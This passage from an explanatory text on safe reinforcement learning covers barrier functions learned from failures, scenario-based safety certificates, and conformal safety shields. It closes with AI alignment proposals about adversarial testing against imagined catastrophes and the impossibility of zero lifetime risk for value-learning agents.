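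In an MDP, damage may come several steps after the action that made it possible. Castellano and colleagues therefore define a barrier function B(s, a), which is 0 if some policy can avoid damage for ever after action a in state s, and −∞ if none can. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates its value now to its value at the next step:

B(s, a) = E[ln(1 − D) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action available there. The logarithm is 0 without damage and −∞ with damage. An average that includes −∞ with any positive probability is itself −∞. An action is therefore unsafe if it can cause damage at once, or if it can lead to a state where every action is unsafe, which is the same rule as in the elimination algorithm.

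The learner starts with B = 0 everywhere and updates it after each observed step:

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + ln(1 − D) + maxₐ′ B(s′, a′).

One observed failure permanently sets B(s, a) to −∞. A single observation is enough because an outcome that has happened must have positive probability. With probability one, the learner never marks a safe action as unsafe. Its list of allowed actions at first includes unsafe actions and shrinks towards the correct list.

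In an earlier version, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, ended each run at the first damage and also considered q(s, a), the probability of ever causing damage after action a in state s under a fixed policy. They showed that q satisfies

q(s, a) = E[D + q(s′, a′)],

and that the barrier for that policy is 0 exactly when q is 0. A learner that has to meet a chance constraint needs to estimate q itself, while one that requires zero probability needs to know only whether q is positive.

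Suppose the robot's learner can try any action from any state, and each time picks at random from the state-action pairs it has not yet marked. At first there are six such pairs.

| What the learner must discover | Chance per draw | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|
| The slope can lead to a fall | 1/6 × 0.1 | 60 |
| The ledge can lead to the slope | 1/5 × 0.2 | 25 |
| "Cross" leads to the ledge | 1/4 × 1 | 4 |

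The learner finds all the unsafe actions after 89 draws on average. It uses unsafe actions about 41 times in the process, but the robot falls only once. This is because the learner avoids the slope after that fall and can mark the ledge and "cross" without another fall.

Castellano and colleagues prove that the average number of draws is always finite and at most

(L + 1) × (|S||A|/ρ) × ln(|S||A| + 1),

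where ρ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities and L is the lag, the longest that one may have to wait for an unsafe action to show its damage. Counting six pairs and a lag of three steps, the bound for the robot is about 467. They acknowledge that it is loose. The same number bounds what they call exposure, the average number of times the learner uses an unsafe action, whether or not it causes damage. This follows because exposure cannot exceed the total number of draws.

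The learner cannot tell when it has found every unsafe action unless it knows ρ. If it knows ρ, it can multiply the bound by 1 + ln(1/δ) to get a number of draws after which it has found them all with probability at least 1 − δ. For the robot with δ = 0.05, this is about 1,870 draws. If the slope caused a fall only once in ten million visits, the first discovery alone would take about 60 million. The "almost sure certainty" of the title therefore refers to the constraint on the policy, not to what the learner knows at a given time.

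Castellano and colleagues state that unsafe events during training are unavoidable with this method. An engineer can use it in a simulator or with cheap machines, but it is unsuitable where a failure must never happen. The method also assumes that the learner can try any action from any state, which suits a simulator better than a real robot, because the robot would have to get to each state before trying an action there.

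In the main experiment, a simulated robot moves around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. It first learned the barrier in two million runs, each of which ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. It then learned to reach a goal using only the actions it estimated to be safe. At every stage of training shown, it reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while a standard learner did so in 49 of 100 after both 20,000 and 50,000 training runs. The comparison doesn't count the two million earlier runs, although an engineer could reuse the barrier for other goals in the same room.

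### Certificates from sampled disturbances

An engineer who knows how a machine responds to each disturbance can support a guarantee with data about the disturbances alone, without observing any failures. In the systems that Wu and colleagues study, the next state is f(x, d), where x is the current state and d is the disturbance. The engineer must know f and the set of possible disturbances, and must be able to observe independent samples of d, but need not know how likely each disturbance is.

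By the equivalence theorem, a system can stay safe indefinitely only if the allowed set contains a robust invariant set. The first step is therefore to compute such a set, S, from the dynamics f and the set of possible disturbances. This step uses no samples, and a system that starts in S stays safe with probability one.

The samples help to certify starting states outside S. Wu and colleagues look for a function h that is zero or negative outside the allowed set and satisfies

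h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x)

for every allowed x outside S and every sampled disturbance d, where γ is a constant greater than 1. If h is positive at the start, it grows by at least the factor γ at each step. It cannot grow for ever, because it has a maximum value H on the allowed states outside S. A system that starts with h at least β therefore reaches S within K steps, where K is the whole-number part of log(H/β)/log γ, plus one, provided that the inequality holds at each step.

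A new disturbance might violate the inequality even though all the sampled ones satisfy it. To limit this risk, Wu and colleagues use the scenario approach, a method for judging how well a solution fitted to samples will cope with new ones. Let m be the number of adjustable coefficients in h. If the number of samples is at least

M = (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance satisfies the inequality for all the certified states at once with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability of reaching S safely, and then of staying safe for ever, is therefore at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 0.01 and K = 10, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

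As before, δ limits the chance that an unlucky sample produces a false certificate. The engineer can make it very small with relatively few extra samples. A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the formula requires 4,382 samples. Making δ a thousand times smaller adds fewer than 1,400 samples, whereas making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number by ten. The program that Wu and colleagues run has one more adjustable number, so they use m + 1 instead of m.

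In a test on the system in a disc, where the maximal safe set covers only a tenth of the area, the method certified about 87 per cent of the disc with ε = 0.03. The guarantee is stronger for starting states that reach S quickly, falling from 0.97 for K = 1 to 0.86 for K = 5 and 0.63 for K = 15. From one starting point, the certified probability of staying safe for ever was 0.94, while an earlier finite-horizon method could guarantee a probability of less than 0.05 after 100 steps.

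These guarantees are a poor measure of how dangerous the disc is. The true risk is tiny over most of it, because large disturbances are very rare. The figure of 0.63 is low because about 1,500 samples cannot rule out a 3 per cent failure rate per step, and the method has to allow for that rate at each of the 15 steps. More samples would raise the guarantee, but no finite number would raise it to one.

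On a system with six state variables, the invariant set covered 6.5 per cent of the allowed states. The method certified that the probability of lasting safety was at least 0.8 for 19 per cent of the allowed states, and at least 0.5 for 73 per cent.

The certificate depends on the assumed set of possible disturbances. If a real disturbance can fall outside that set, the system may be able to leave S, and states certified as safe with probability one may be unsafe. A transition missing from a discrete model causes the same problem. Overestimating the set of disturbances is safer but makes S smaller, and if S is empty, the method certifies nothing.

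### Uncertainty about the current state

A controller can use a list of safe actions only if it can identify its current state. Many robots estimate their state from camera images with a neural network, which sometimes makes mistakes. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

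Conformal prediction, a statistical method, chooses the set of candidate states using labelled images held out of the network's training. It uses the network's errors on these images to determine how many states to include so that, for a new image from the same source, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

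If the robot's camera cannot distinguish the dock from the corridor, the set contains both. The safe actions are "stay" and "go" at the dock and "back" in the corridor, so no action is safe in both places, although the robot would have a safe action in either place if it knew where it was.

Scarbro and colleagues call an action acceptable in a state if some later policy keeps the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps to at most λ. For a system that always knows its state and never gets stuck, they prove that the probability of failure within n steps is at most

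1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, this bound reaches 96 per cent after 30 steps, and only λ = 0 keeps it at zero for every n. The zero bound no longer holds when the state is estimated from camera images, because the predicted set may omit the true state with probability up to α, and the shield may then permit an action that is dangerous in that state.

The shield also changes which states the system visits, so the images it receives in use may differ from those used to choose the sets, and the probability of 1 − α may no longer hold. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but they leave a proof of safety under imperfect perception to future work.

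They tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that follows the centre line of an airport taxiway. The network had to choose among 15 combinations of position and heading. Compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate, the conformal shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and was more likely to complete its run than with the other shield. At 99 per cent and above, the predicted sets were larger, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

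Getting stuck is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, which can stop and call for help, but not for one in the air. The calculated probabilities also assume that the network's errors depend only on the true state and are drawn independently at each step, but low sun could cause the same error in many images in a row.

### Catastrophes and learned values

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, also consider failures that must not happen even once. In one proposal, the agent learns from imagined catastrophes, and a single catastrophe in the real environment counts as complete failure. The proposal assumes a judge, such as a human analyst, who can tell whether a record of an agent's observations and actions is catastrophic, even an imagined one. The designer can consult the judge during training, but the agent has no time to do so while acting.

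The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a disastrous decision and its observations were plausible enough that it should have coped with them. The proposal also assumes that some policies never cause a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. This is a worst-case requirement, as in robust invariance.

With unlimited access to the judge, the designer could test the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. Whenever a test ended in catastrophe, the designer would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 (ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1) and start again. A competent learner would eventually pass every test, but the number of environments grows exponentially, so nobody could test them all.

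A second program can instead act as the environment and try to cause a catastrophe. The real episode begins only after this adversary has failed N times in a row. If its attempts are independent, the rule of three bounds its chance of success per attempt at about 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. The bound does not cover situations that the adversary never creates.

Critics question whether any policy is safe. If the environment can produce any observations a computer could generate, and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the agent does. The designer must either limit the possible environments, which risks excluding a real one, or have the judge assess the agent's decisions as well as their outcomes.

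Another argument from the same field concerns agents that learn human values from observations. Such an agent must be able to learn almost any set of values, so some finite sequence of observations would convince it that people are better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and they have a positive probability of producing exactly that sequence. The agent therefore cannot be safe over its lifetime with probability one. If the sequence required a thousand independent flips, each with probability 10⁻¹⁵, the total probability would be 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is still above zero.

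The agent may still become safe in the long run. With probability one, the proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low rate, and a competent learner should be able to allow for such rare errors. The argument also gives no practical reason to fear the agent, since a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ is far below any risk that people worry about. A designer who requires zero risk has to leave cosmic rays out of the model, but a chance constraint over the agent's working life can be met with them included.
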